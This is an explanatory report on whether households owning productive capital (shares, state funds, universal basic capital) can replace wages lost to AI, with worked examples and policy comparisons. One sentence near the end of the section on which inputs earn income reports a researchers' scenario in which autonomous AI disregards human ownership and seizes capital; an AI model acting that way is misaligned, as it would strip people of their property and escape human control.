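# Household ownership of productive capital as protection in an AI economy

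## What does it mean for households to own productive capital?

Productive capital means assets that yield income or useful output, such as machines, power plants, computers and shares in companies. Most working-age households own little of it and live mainly on wages. Economists, technology executives and policy writers have proposed spreading ownership more widely because they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to lower what people can earn by working. A household without wages needs another claim on what the economy produces, and owning capital is one. Depending on the proposal, households would own solar panels, computing power, shares in an employer, a stake in a state fund, or an investment account in their own name.

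### Wages, transfers and capital income

A wage pays for work and ends when the job ends. A transfer is a payment from the state that does not depend on owning anything. Examples include unemployment benefit and a universal basic income (UBI), which is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Capital income is the rent, interest or share of a firm's profits that people receive from owning assets.

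A share is a fraction of a company, so someone who holds 1,000 of a company's 1 million shares owns 0.1% of it. The company may pay shareholders part of its profit in cash, called a dividend. If the share price rises, the owner can also sell for more than the purchase price and make a capital gain. A household that has lost its wages can spend dividends while keeping its shares, but it has to sell shares to spend a capital gain. Long-lived funds often set a payout rate, the percentage of the portfolio's value that they pay out each year, and sell assets when dividends fall short. At a payout rate of 4%, $100,000 of shares provides $4,000 a year.

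Shares usually carry votes as well, on who sits on the board and whether to merge with another company. But shareholders' influence over these decisions often doesn't match how much they own. Some companies give their founders shares with extra votes, and people who own shares through an index fund, which buys every company in a market index, generally leave the voting to the fund's manager. A holding also becomes a smaller percentage of the company when the company issues new shares to others, which is called dilution. If the company above issues another 250,000 shares, the 0.1% stake becomes 0.08%.

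Economists split a country's income the same way, into the labour share, which goes to workers, and the capital share, which goes to owners of capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, reports that the capital share in developed countries has moved between 20% and 40%, so workers have received roughly 60% to 80%. Any exact figure depends on how statisticians treat the self-employed, whose earnings combine labour and capital income.

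### Why AI raises the question

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) bases its survey of policy proposals on the fact that nobody can own more than one brain. People's skills vary, but within limits, so the ability to work is spread fairly evenly. People can accumulate capital without any such limit and leave it to their children.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in publicly traded companies.

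Concentrated ownership of an asset has little effect on income inequality if the asset earns little. Trammell and Patel point out that two firms produce 60% to 80% of America's carrots, and this barely affects income inequality. Capital as a whole earns far more than carrots do, and AI could raise its share of income further. In the framework of Growiec and colleagues, overall inequality is a weighted sum of the inequality in each factor of production, with each factor weighted by the square of its share of income. (Extra terms account for overlap, because people with a lot of capital also tend to have valuable skills.) When income moves from labour to capital, capital gets more weight, and it is less evenly spread than labour. Whether the labour share will fall depends on whether AI replaces workers or makes them more useful.

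If labor's share of income does fall, the effect on inequality depends largely on who owns the capital. Milanovic (2017), in *Increasing capital income share and its effect on personal income inequality*, compared several kinds of society. Where most people have some capital income but the rich have much more, a rising capital share translates almost directly into a higher Gini coefficient. In a "socialist world", where everyone has the same capital income, it does not have to raise the Gini.

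Suppose ten households share a national income of $1 million, the labour share is 70%, and each household earns $70,000 in wages. One household owns 80% of the capital, and the other nine split the rest equally. The largest owner's total income is $310,000, and each of the others has about $76,700. If the labour share falls to 30% and national income stays the same, the largest owner gets $590,000 and the others get about $45,600 each. National income would have to grow by about 68% to restore the nine households' original incomes. With equal ownership, every household would have $100,000 both before and after the change.

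Trammell and Patel make a similar calculation for the United States. If everyone held their wealth in the same index fund of all capital, and the capital share rose to 100%, the income Gini would reach about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect the actual figure to be higher than 0.75, because the poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making computers or robots.

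### Who owns shares now

American households as a group held $52.1 trillion of shares directly on 30 June 2026, and another $21.9 trillion through pensions, life insurers and similar vehicles. Together, these holdings made up a record 48.2% of households' financial assets. *American Households Own More of the Stock Market Than at Any Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports these figures from the US Federal Reserve.

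Most household-owned productive capital belongs to a small group. Outside pensions and retirement accounts, the wealthiest 10% of households own 88% of shares and mutual funds, the next 40% own 11%, and the bottom half own 0.6%. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American Families* (Liverance, 2026) takes these numbers from the Fed's data for the second quarter of 2026. Including retirement accounts lowers the top group's share to about 82%, according to a calculation by Liverance's outlet, 24/7 Wall St., from a Fed survey. This figure is not an official statistic, but it is more relevant here because most families that own shares own them through retirement accounts.

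The 0.6% figure is uncertain. The official series on FRED, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%*, showed 1.1% for the first quarter of 2026. The Fed builds these estimates by combining quarterly totals with a household survey done every three years, so the new 2025 survey may have prompted a revision, though this is a guess. Some figures for the top are also higher. Gardels writes in *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* that the top 10% own 93% of all equities. None of these differences changes the overall picture much.

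Most families own some shares, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts. The proportion fell from 58% in 2022 to 56% in 2025, according to the same survey (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). Only 19% held shares directly in 2025. Among those direct holders, the median holding was $30,000 but the average was $524,300, because a fairly small number of portfolios were very large.

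Retirement accounts extend capital ownership to less wealthy families. *Americans' retirement savings grow as more families participate in plans* (Revell, 2026) cites a survey in which 54.9% of families have a 401(k), an employer's savings plan, or an IRA, an individual one. The median balance is $106,000, which would provide $4,240 a year at a 4% payout rate. US tax law also penalises most withdrawals before the age of 59½, so a 40-year-old who loses a job to automation may well own productive capital but get little help from it.

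Another problem with relying on these accounts is that people fund them from their wages. In *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that long spells of white-collar unemployment would force families to draw down savings and tap retirement accounts, and would interrupt the process of turning wages into assets. If so, AI would close the main route to share ownership just when households needed it.

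Wealth is less concentrated than share ownership, but not by enough to help most households much. The top 1% of households held 31.7% of US wealth in the third quarter of 2025, nearly as much as the bottom 90% combined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). Trammell and Patel say that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. They add that private firms, including many AI startups, now hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000, and that small savers mostly cannot invest in these firms. Ownership of compute, the hardware and processing time used to train and run AI, is even more concentrated. Five companies control about 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to CSIS.

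### What AI has done to jobs and pay so far

Transformative AI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work without people, has not arrived. In September 2026, Growiec and colleagues called AI's economic impact "disappointing" outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They attribute this to slow adoption and the time companies need to reorganise their work, but still expect a large effect later.

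Broad US statistics show some softening but no collapse. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) puts unemployment at 3.7% during the 2022 survey and 4.2% during the 2025 survey. Median family income rose 7% after inflation while average income fell 6%, and income inequality narrowed slightly, which is the opposite of what an AI-driven shift towards capital would produce. But the survey covers income from the previous year, so its latest income figures are for 2024 and are too old to settle anything about 2026. In a separate household survey released in May, the Federal Reserve (2026) described financial well-being in 2025 as consistent with recent years.

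Forecasts of job losses rest mostly on exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically do. CSIS counts roughly 20 million Americans in the office, administrative and business occupations that Goldman Sachs rates as most exposed, with 35% to 46% of their tasks automatable today. Girishankar adds that it is uncertain how quickly this exposure will lead to job losses. A worker whose employer automates 40% of the job may lose the job or may spend the freed time on the other 60%.

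Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minniti and co-authors, who found that AI development lowers the labour share across European regions. The direction of this effect matches the theory, but the finding doesn't show what has happened in the United States or how large the effect would be with the much more capable systems of late 2026.

Shares made up a record 33% of US household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) attributes the record to an AI-driven rally. So far, then, AI has visibly enriched people who own shares, while its effect on people who live on wages is less clear. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and a reversal would hurt the same households.

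### An older idea

Proposals to spread capital ownership long predate AI. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), the revolutionary writer Thomas Paine argued that private landownership had deprived most people of a natural inheritance. He wanted a national fund, financed by a tax on estates, to pay everyone £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. In *The Capitalist Manifesto* (1958), the American lawyer Louis Kelso and the philosopher Mortimer Adler argued that workers should own capital because machines were doing more and more of the production. Kelso also devised the employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a US retirement trust that holds shares of the employer for its workers. The British economist James Meade, also worried about automation, argued for a "property-owning democracy" in 1964. The philosopher John Rawls borrowed the concept and preferred it to a welfare state, which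 guarantees a minimum standard of living but often leaves wealth, and the political influence that comes with it, in few hands. Huang and Manning bring Rawls into the AI debate in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*. They call the practical version predistribution, which means changing who owns assets or what they earn, instead of taxing and transferring income afterwards.

### Five forms of ownership

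Current proposals use "household ownership" to mean quite different arrangements. The table describes the typical form of each, using US rules for employer shares.

| Form | Who holds title | Who votes or decides | What it pays | Can the household sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy equipment, such as rooftop solar | The household, or a leasing company | The owner, within grid rules; there are no shares to vote | Lower bills, and credit for exported power | Yes if it owns the panels, usually along with the house |
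| Compute | The household if it buys hardware; otherwise a public or community pool | The hardware's owner, or the pool's managers | Processing time to use or rent out | Hardware yes; an allocation only if the rules allow it |
| Employer shares in an ESOP | A trust, on the workers' behalf | In private firms the trustee on most matters, workers on a few large ones such as mergers | Mainly the account's value after the worker leaves or retires | Generally not before leaving; a private firm must then offer to buy the shares |
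| State-held fund | The state | The fund's managers, under the government's rules | Cash to citizens, or money for the public budget | No |
| Individual account | The person, often through a fund | The person for direct holdings; the manager for an index fund | Dividends and capital gains | Yes, after any lock-up period |

Actual proposals often mix these. Gardels argues for universal basic capital (UBC), which would give every person income-yielding assets in their own name, and insists that the state should only collect the shares and never own them. Yet one plan Gardels describes uses a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Large listed companies would give the fund 2% of their value in shares each year, and every adult who votes would get an account that tracks the stock market and stays locked for at least 20 years.

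The lock is there so that returns can compound, but it also helps protect households from losing their capital. A household that can sell its stake can raise cash in an emergency, but it can also end up with nothing. Today, someone who has nothing left can go back to work and save again. In a fully automated economy there would be no wages to save from, and Trammell and Patel suggest that, without other redistribution, the law might have to cap how fast people spend their capital.

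## How much capital would a household need to replace lost wages?

A household that withdraws 4% of its capital each year needs $1.5 million to replace a $60,000 wage ($60,000 divided by 0.04). A portfolio that returns 7% in a year when prices rise 3% can pay out about 4%, leaving the rest to preserve its purchasing power. A more cautious household that withdraws 3% needs $2 million, and one that risks withdrawing 5% needs $1.2 million.

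Some households could manage with less. A worker whose pay falls by 40% from $60,000 has to replace only $24,000 a year, which takes $600,000 at 4%. Someone who needs the full $60,000 a year for just 20 years could start with about $815,000, assuming a return of 4% after inflation, but would have nothing left at the end.

Few American families have close to these amounts. The median family had a net worth of about $193,000 in 2022, according to Fortune (2023), and EconoTimes' *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%* (2026) puts the increase by 2025 at 2%. Allowing for inflation, that is around $220,000 in 2025 dollars. A 4% payout would be $8,800 a year, or 15% of the lost wage, and this counts the family's home as if it paid dividends. Families headed by someone aged 75 or over are the wealthiest age group, and their median is $504,000, a third of the amount needed (CBS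 News, *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*). Only families near the top have enough. The richest tenth have a median net worth of $3.6 million, which would pay $144,000 a year (ABC News, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*, 2026).

Dividing existing wealth equally wouldn't be enough either. Each household would get about $1.26 million, based on the totals in Sherwood News' *The average American family is worth more than a million bucks*. PYMNTS's *Wall Street Rally Overpowers Housing Slump to Lift Household Wealth* (2026) gives household net worth as 7.94 times annual disposable income, so a 4% payout on all of it, houses included, would equal 32% of that income. A single household can replace its lost wages by acquiring $1.5 million, but all households can't do so at once unless capital becomes more valuable relative to income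 or pays out more.

### The same sum for a whole country

For a country, the calculation is easier with income than with wealth. Suppose national income per head is 100, with 60 from wages and 40 from capital. If AI raises income to 150 and lowers the labour share to 30%, wages fall to 45 and capital income rises to 105. Sharing about 14% of capital income (15/105) equally among the population would replace the 15 lost in wages. If the labour share falls to 30% but income doesn't grow, wages fall to 30 and capital income rises to 70, so the share needed is about 43% (30/70).

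| Income per head | Labour share | Wages | Capital income | Claim needed if owners receive all capital income | Claim needed if firms reinvest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 | 43% | 86% |
| 150 | 30% | 45 | 105 | 14% | 29% |
| 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 | None | None |
| 100 | 0% | 0 | 100 | 60% | Impossible (120%) |
| 150 | 0% | 0 | 150 | 40% | 80% |
| 300 | 0% | 0 | 300 | 20% | 40% |

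The last column matters because firms don't pay out all their profit. A single household can get at reinvested profit by selling some shares. Households as a whole can't, because the firms have already spent the money on machines. The example also ignores taxes and wear and tear, and assumes that all capital income stays in the country. (The sums would be the same if the state taxed 14% of capital income and paid it out equally.)

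A claim of 14% restores people's old purchasing power, but their share of national income still falls from 60% to 40% (60 out of 150). Keeping a 60% share takes a claim of 43%, however much the economy grows. The share matters for buying things that growth doesn't make more plentiful, such as land in a popular city.

An equal claim also works badly when losses are unequal. If four workers earn 15 each and AI eliminates one job, total wages fall from 60 to 45. Sharing the missing 15 equally gives everyone 3.75, so the person without a job gets back a quarter of the lost wage while the other three end up better off. Equal payments large enough to replace the whole lost wage would require a claim on 57% of capital income. The 14% figure is therefore a minimum, and it fits better when everyone's pay falls together than when some people lose all their wages.

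### Which inputs earn the income

How far the labour share falls depends on what stays scarce. Growiec and colleagues build their framework on this idea. Output, Y, comes from physical capital, K, and cognitive input, S. Physical capital means buildings and machines, including compute and robots. Cognitive input means the instructions that operate the machines, and it comes from human cognitive work, H, or from AI software:

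Y = F(K, S), where S = G(H, AI)

To illustrate, they use constant-elasticity functions, a standard way for economists to describe how easily one input can replace another:

Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ)

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω]^(1/ω)

The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1. The exponent θ is negative, which makes machines and instructions complements, so more of one has limited use without more of the other. The exponent ω determines whether AI can do the work without people. It cannot if ω is negative, but it can if ω is above 0 (and at most 1).

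When two inputs are complements, most of the income goes to the scarcer one. Suppose θ = −1 and α = ½, values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. The share of income going to physical capital is then S/(K + S). With 3 units of physical capital and 2 of cognitive input, it is 40%. If AI multiplies cognitive input by ten, the share rises to 87%, and if by a hundred, to 98.5%. But output rises to only about 2.2 and 2.5 times its original level, because there aren't enough machines to carry out the extra instructions, and further growth requires more of them.

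Growiec and colleagues apply this to three stages of AI:

- *AI as a tool.* People still have to direct the work. AI improves faster than people do, so human input becomes the scarce part of S. AI software's share of income rises for a while and then shrinks towards zero. Labour and physical capital end up with stable shares.
- *Partial automation.* AI can do some essential tasks alone, and others still need people. Workers move to the tasks that AI can't do, where they are scarce and well paid. AI raises output by much more than in the tool stage, and its share may stay high for longer, but the income shares end up in the same place.
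- *Transformative AI.* People are no longer a bottleneck, so labour's share falls towards zero. Physical capital becomes the bottleneck and its share approaches 100%.

Even when AI does all the work, software's share shrinks, because developers can copy a trained model onto any suitable computer almost immediately, whereas somebody has to build the computer, so software becomes abundant while hardware stays scarce. This may take time. If AI can operate much of the existing machinery, hardware will be plentiful at first, and software owners could earn a great deal before hardware becomes the bottleneck.

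A household that wants protection from full automation should own data centres, robots and power plants, and should be careful about relying on a company whose only asset is a model. In the other two stages, labour keeps a stable share of income, and most households would need much less capital, or none.

There are reasons not to take the 100% figure literally. It requires AI to keep outgrowing physical capital indefinitely, but the framework's baseline assumptions have physical capital and cognitive input growing at the same rate in the long run. With equal growth rates, the formula would give each a constant share, and the owners of software would keep theirs. The framework also leaves out land and energy, either of which could become the next bottleneck, and Growiec and colleagues say they aren't making quantitative predictions. Finally, shares protect households only if property rights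 hold, and the researchers describe a scenario in which autonomous AI disregards human ownership and takes the capital.

### When machines build machines

Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They reason that as long as production needs workers, each addition of capital is less useful than the last, just as a worker with two hammers gains little from a third. Returns therefore fall and wages rise, which keeps wealth from concentrating without limit.

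They expect full automation to remove this correction. Robots that can build and operate other robots stay useful as they multiply, so capital's share of income rises towards 100% and accumulating capital is enough to sustain growth. The growth rate then depends on how much people save. If machines return 20% a year and their owners reinvest half of that, the capital stock grows by 10% a year. If the owners spend the whole return, the stock doesn't grow. The generous case in the national example, where income grows by half and owners still receive all capital income, is therefore hard to sustain in such an economy.

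A household would need less capital if returns were high. Trammell and Patel think interest rates under full automation would probably be many times higher than 5%. At 20%, $300,000 would produce $60,000 a year. But a household that spends its whole return would not increase its capital, while someone with $30 million who spends 1% of it a year would double it in about four years at the same return.

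The payout rule could also cut a household's income while dividends rise. Trammell and Patel expect an index fund's dividends to rise with automation, but note that share prices may fall. When interest rates are 4%, a share that pays $4 a year forever is worth $100. If the dividend doubles to $8 and interest rates rise to 16%, the share is worth $50. A household living on dividends then has twice as much to spend, but one that still withdraws 4% of its portfolio's value each year has half as much.

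Whether any of this happens depends on how easily capital can replace labour. Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates of this substitutability are well below the level at which accumulation leads to a spiral. Trammell and Patel agree about the historical record, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. These estimates are good evidence against Piketty's account of the past, but they come from economies where machines needed people, so they are weak evidence about machines that can work without them. Labour's share of income could even rise if labour remains a bottleneck for some important services.

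### When foreigners own the machines

The people who lose wages may live in a different country from the owners of the AI. In the national example, if foreigners own 40% of the capital, residents receive only 63 of the 105 in capital income, and the claim needed rises from 14% to 24%.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates how capital ownership changes over time, modelling many individual households and tracking every payment from payer to recipient. In the simulation, a foreign company supplies the AI and charges more than its costs, and the excess leaves the country as a licence fee worth about 13% of output a year. If the fee isn't taxed, the company uses it to buy the host country's capital and eventually owns about 70% of that capital. If residents own the AI company, this shift in ownership doesn't occur, but wealth inequality within the country is higher,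 with a Gini coefficient of 0.60 instead of 0.54.

The 70% figure depends heavily on how Wossnig set up the model. The model has no trade in goods, so the foreign company can spend its income only on the host country's assets. In reality, it could also spend that income on goods and services to take home, and Wossnig treats the figure as one end of a range. The 13% fee is also an assumption. Wossnig considers it conservative, and in versions of the model where the fee grows with automation, foreigners end up with nearly all the capital.

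Most proposals for sharing AI wealth are American. Many leading AI companies are American too, so the problem for the United States is mainly how to distribute the wealth within the country. A British or Polish household with a claim only on domestic companies could receive little of the income from AI, and would do better with shares from around the world.

Wossnig's model also supports owning a different asset from the one that Growiec and colleagues favour. In the simulation, competition eliminates the profit on robots and data centres, and the lasting income goes to whoever owns the AI software. The results differ because Growiec and colleagues assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes, while Wossnig assumes that the AI company has enough market power to keep charging a markup. Nobody knows yet which assumption is closer to the truth, so a household that invests in only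 one of the two assets could choose the wrong one.

### Shares as insurance

Uncertainty about how far AI will go is itself an argument for owning capital. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, argue that broadly held shares insure people against this uncertainty. If AI stalls, returns are modest, but people still have their wages. If AI transforms the economy, wages fall and returns are likely to rise. This adjustment happens automatically, without governments having to forecast AI's progress. It would also help when falling wages leave governments short of money, since tax systems depend heavily on wages. Their argument covers both public funds and individually owned shares.

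In the national example, suppose people hold a claim on 14% of capital income before anyone knows how AI will affect the economy. If AI stalls, they keep their wages of 60 and get about 6 more from the claim. If AI raises income to 150, they lose 15 in wages and the claim pays 15. But if the labour share falls and income doesn't grow, they lose 30 and the claim pays only 10. Shares therefore insure people well against AI that makes a country much richer, but poorly against AI that is just good enough to replace workers and adds little to output.

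The argument is also stronger for people who receive their shares free than for people who buy them, because investors already expect AI to earn a lot. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $200 each if AI succeeds and $20 if it stalls. If investors think the two outcomes are equally likely, they will pay about $110, ignoring interest and any reward for risk, and a buyer gains 82% if AI succeeds. If investors are 90% sure of success, the price is $182, and a buyer gains 10% if AI succeeds and loses 89% if it stalls. The shares are still worth more if AI succeeds, but a household that buys when investors are already confident gets very little protection for its money. Axios reports that American households' share portfolios gained 18% in 2025, so share prices probably already reflect at least some of this optimism.

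AI could also succeed without producing much profit. Competing developers may pass the gains on to their customers, as Growiec and colleagues' fading software share implies. Prices are falling fast. Dave Friedman, a critic of AI taxes quoted by Wossnig, says the price per token, the unit of text that AI companies bill for, drops roughly two-hundred-fold a year. This doesn't show that profits are falling, since costs are also falling and usage is rising. But if competition does eliminate the profits, households will benefit through cheaper products, which are less help to someone with no income to buy them.

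A more immediate danger is that share prices and employment fall together. Korinek and Lockwood's argument assumes that people lose wages because AI works, but they could also lose them because AI disappoints. Investors would sell their shares, companies would cancel data centres, and the downturn would spread to other employers. Suppose a household with $1.5 million loses half of it in a crash and loses its wages in the same month. If it keeps spending $60,000 a year, it withdraws 8% of the remaining $750,000 annually, and it has to sell more shares to raise the same money while prices are low. Retirees face the same problem, but they generally don't have children to raise or a career change to pay for.

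Some of the gains may go to private firms, which are mostly closed to small savers. Trammell and Patel argue that young firms produce a large part of economic growth while they are still private. A firm whose value lies in secret technology has less reason to list on a stock exchange, because small investors can't easily judge what it is worth. Savers can still own part of such a firm through a listed company that has invested in it. AI might also make private firms easier to value and small savings easier to pool, though Trammell and Patel doubt that this would close the gap completely.

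### AI companies or the whole market?

Shares in AI companies are a more direct hedge than a broad index fund. If these companies take over work from the rest of the economy, their owners gain the most, while an index fund also holds the firms they put out of business. Some proposals, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a public fund, focus on AI companies for a similar reason.

But a concentrated holding protects a household only if it, or the fund acting for it, picks the right companies. The profit could go to model developers, as in Wossnig's simulation, or to the owners of chips, robots and data centres, as Growiec and colleagues expect. It could also go to ordinary businesses that buy cheap AI and cut their costs. A broad index contains listed firms of all three kinds. It pays less than the best choice would have, but no one has to identify that choice in advance.

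Concentrated holdings also tend to fall further. Over six weeks in October and November 2026, the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by about 10%, and the Nasdaq 100, which has a larger proportion of technology companies, fell by about 17%. These figures come from market prices displayed beside two articles on the same website, *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (Duprey, 2026) and Liverance's article. That is a weak source, and the Nasdaq 100 is only a rough stand-in for AI shares. Still, a 17% fall turns $1.5 million into about $1.25 million and cuts a 4% payout from $60,000 to about $50,000. In the broader index, the payout would be about $54,000.

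For a household that has to live on the money, the broad index seems the better main investment, and for households outside the United States, a global index seems better still. Both would still fall in a general crash. Keeping two years' spending in cash would give the household time to wait for a recovery, but at $60,000 a year that is $120,000, more than half of the median family's net worth.

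## Why own capital rather than receive a tax-funded income?

A government can give people the same income either by taxing capital income and dividing the money or by giving everyone shares. Suppose the capital in a three-person economy earns 90 a year, of which Ana receives 80, Ben 10 and Cleo nothing. If the state taxes capital income at 30% and divides the 27 it collects equally, everyone gets 9. If it instead takes 30% of each person's shares and divides those equally, everyone gets shares that earn 9.

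| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income at the start | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Income with the tax and equal payments | 85 | 36 | 29 |
| Income with the shares divided | 85 | 36 | 29 |
| Capital owned with the tax | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Capital owned with the shares divided | 72% | 18% | 10% |

The two policies give the same result for any starting distribution. Someone with capital income c ends up with (1 − t)c + tm, where t is the tax rate or the fraction of shares divided, and m is the average capital income. Everyone's distance from the average shrinks by the fraction t. Ana, for example, starts 50 above the average of 30 and ends 35 above it.

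Growiec and colleagues get the same result from their model of an automating economy. A capital tax that funds a UBI produces the same after-tax income distribution as UBC, as long as the UBI rises in line with total capital income. At the extreme, a 100% tax and completely equal ownership each eliminate inequality in capital income. The case for ownership therefore has to rest on differences beyond the initial payment, such as how the payment grows, how easily the wealthy can avoid funding it, or who controls the capital.

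### Which one keeps up with growth?

If capital income doubles to 180, Cleo's shares pay her 18, and a UBI that distributes 30% of capital income also pays her 18. But if the law fixes the UBI at 9, she still gets 9, and a 15% tax is enough to fund it. Growiec and colleagues point out that capital owners would have a reason to lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than their profits. If capital income grows by 10% a year and legislators raise the UBI by 3% a year, a UBI that starts at 30% of capital income falls to about 16% after ten years, even though no one voted to cut it.

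Growiec and colleagues say that UBC avoids this problem because its payments follow the capital stock automatically. That is true if firms grow by reinvesting profits, since Cleo keeps her 10%, but not if they grow by selling new shares to Ana while Cleo spends her dividends. Capital could then double while Cleo's stake shrinks to 5% and still pays 9. New companies cause the same problem, because Cleo owns no part of a firm founded after the shares were divided. A UBC scheme therefore has to keep adding shares to cover new investment, which a tax on capital income covers automatically.

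### Evasion and companies that leave

If Ana hides 20 of her capital income, the tax raises 21 instead of 27, and everyone's payment falls from 9 to 7. Cleo's shares would still pay 9, because a company normally pays the same dividend on every share of the same class. Growiec and colleagues speculate that a capital tax gives owners more reason than UBC does to hide assets or move them abroad. But Ana could divert profits from a company she controls, for example by paying herself a huge salary. Cleo would then depend on company law and the courts, rather than the tax office, to protect her.

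The state also has to acquire the shares. A one-time transfer doesn't tax new investment. If Ana then invests 100 at a return of 20%, she keeps all 20, compared with 14 under a 30% tax on returns. This matters in an automated economy that grows only as fast as people save. But a scheme that collects new shares every year works much like an annual tax and gives owners similar reasons to leave. Even a one-time transfer may make them expect another. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues describe would base each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so that moving its headquarters wouldn't reduce the contribution.

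Research on wealth taxes suggests that some wealthy people move away, but not many. Wossnig cites a finding that each percentage point of tax reduces the number of top wealth-holders in a country by around 2%. AI companies may be more mobile than people, since their most valuable asset is intellectual property, which they can transfer to a foreign subsidiary on paper.

Shares have an advantage over a UBI when a company moves abroad. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that shareholders receive dividends wherever the firm goes, while a UBI depends on the state's power to tax firms in its own territory. (By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean roughly what this report calls transformative AI.) This advantage is limited because a government can also tax its residents on their foreign shares, and the company's new host country can tax dividends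 before they are sent abroad. The advantage is largest when the company and its wealthy owners both leave.

When a country imports its AI, the owners are abroad, where it can't tax them. In Wossnig's simulation, taxes on corporate profits, robots and compute mostly miss the licence fee that a foreign AI company charges. A levy on the company's local revenue does reach the fee, and so does a tax on the fee as it leaves the country. Owning shares in the foreign company would also work, but someone would first have to pay for the shares.

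### Ownership doesn't replace taxation

A state that owns capital can still promise more than it can afford. If a fund owns 30% of the capital in the three-person economy, it earns 27. If the state promises each person 15, it needs 45 and has to find another 18.

Wossnig's simulation follows 2,000 simulated people through automation under several policies. In two of them, the state either owns capital or runs a citizens' fund that pays equal dividends. In both, the state promises a universal income and spends 10% of output on running the government, but taxes income at only 15%. Its debt compounds to about 420 times annual output per head. A government that taxes income at 30% and pays a universal income stays solvent, and gradually uses its surpluses to buy most of the country's shares. Wossnig concludes that solvency depends on whether taxes cover the state's promises, not on the form of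 ownership.

The arithmetic behind this conclusion is sound, but the simulation is a weak test of it. The two ownership schemes that failed also had the lower tax rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ownership. The model keeps the economy at full capacity and lets government debt reach 420 times output per head, though a real government would lose access to credit long before then.

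Redistributing income can leave ownership almost as concentrated as before. In the simulation, the Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.58 with a 30% income tax and a UBI, compared with 0.63 with no government. In the three-person economy, Ana still owns 89% of the capital after paying the income tax. A wealth tax that moves shares to the state lowers the simulation's Gini coefficient to about 0.15. Wossnig treats this drop as an upper bound, because the state takes the shares at their accounting value and the transfer doesn't affect prices.

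### How much control does each scheme give?

Trammell and Ho think that most of the disagreement between these schemes is about control of the capital. They order the options from least control for citizens to most:

- *Philanthropy.* The owners of the robots choose to give money away, perhaps because they expect it of one another. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this.
- *UBI.* Citizens elect the politicians who tax and regulate companies.
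- *A sovereign wealth fund.* The state can also vote as a shareholder, including in companies that have moved abroad.
- *UBC.* Citizens vote their own shares and receive their own dividends, without the state in between.
- *UBC with kill switches.* Each citizen also gets a device that can direct, shut down or even destroy some piece of valuable equipment.

A kill switch would give people without jobs something like the ability to strike. Trammell and Ho include it mainly to illustrate the principle, and they warn of immense risks if it were done badly. Switching off one server would achieve little, so people would have to act together, but a switch powerful enough to matter on its own would let one person damage equipment that others depend on.

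The order isn't strict. Trammell and Ho note that a democratically run fund that uses its votes aggressively could give citizens more influence than millions of separate small shareholders have. A majority owner can also outvote everyone else under UBC. Ana still has 72% of the votes after the state divides 30% of the shares. Growiec and colleagues argue that people shouldn't be able to transfer or accumulate their UBC holdings, because inequality would otherwise return. Trammell and Ho mention that a government could also ban borrowing against future UBI payments. For a household, shares it can't sell would be quite similar to an income it can't borrow against.

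People who want control could also use their UBI to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might provide the assets instead:

- *People may save too little or invest badly.* They are used to living on wages and to trusting the state to look after them.
- *Concentrated ownership may endanger everyone else.* In a world of self-replicating drones, the wealthiest people could turn their capital into political power. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects even people who don't own guns.
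- *The state may be able to do it more cheaply.* A large fund can invest in private firms that are closed to small savers, and can vote on behalf of everyone.

The best reason to give households assets rather than cash seems to be that a household without capital may put others at risk too. If spreading ownership protects everyone, a household given cash has an incentive to spend it on something else and let others buy the shares. The concern that people save too little is a weaker reason, since the state could pay part of a UBI into a savings account by default. Lower costs are a reason to prefer a state fund to individual accounts.

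### Would a government keep paying people it doesn't need?

The main political argument for ownership is that people whose labour has no value also lose their bargaining power. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine) argues that companies pay workers well because they need them, and governments build schools partly because educated people pay more tax. Once AI does the work, neither has an economic reason to invest in people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that governments will respond less to citizens whose support they no longer need. Huang and Manning summarise the argument as "no representation without taxation".

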